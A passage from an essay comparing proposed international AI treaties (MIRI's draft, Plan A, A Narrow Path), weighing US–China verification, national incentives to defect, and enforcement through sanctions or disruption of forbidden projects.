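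These problems are a reason to change the treaty rather than give up on having one. International inspectors already visit Chinese civil nuclear sites and work with agencies that belong to Party-led ministries. The critic suggests copying that arrangement, which relies more on competence and outside checks than on independence. MIRI's draft and Plan A are closer to this than A Narrow Path is, because both let the United States and China check each other directly.

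National incentives are harder to fix. Access to foreign chips gives China a reason to cooperate, but only until it can make enough of its own. The United States has a reason to stay out now because it would give up its lead. MIRI estimates that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

Alexander thinks China would accept a deal because it is behind and an enforced tie would improve its position. That motive could help get a treaty signed, but it might not keep China in for twenty years. The red-teaming critic recommends building in incentives from the start, including sanctions for leaving, access to chips and safe AI models, and a share in any later profits. A Narrow Path leaves most of this to Phase 1. The joint laboratory might be attractive enough to keep members in, but only if they trusted one another to share its results.

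Plan A would instead make leaving less useful by destroying the new data centres. Rodriguez objected that governments might refuse to wreck their own economies, so a country could leave and keep its chips. Kokotajlo agreed that this could happen if other countries thought the defector's AI was probably safe. He still thought several years of slower, more open research would leave everyone better off than a race today.

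MIRI expects that if only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. It thinks the two countries together would bring in nearly everyone else by offering security guarantees and access to AI to those who join and imposing sanctions on those who refuse. As a last resort, members could disrupt a forbidden project. Each attempt could start a conflict, and a longer halt would leave time for more attempts.
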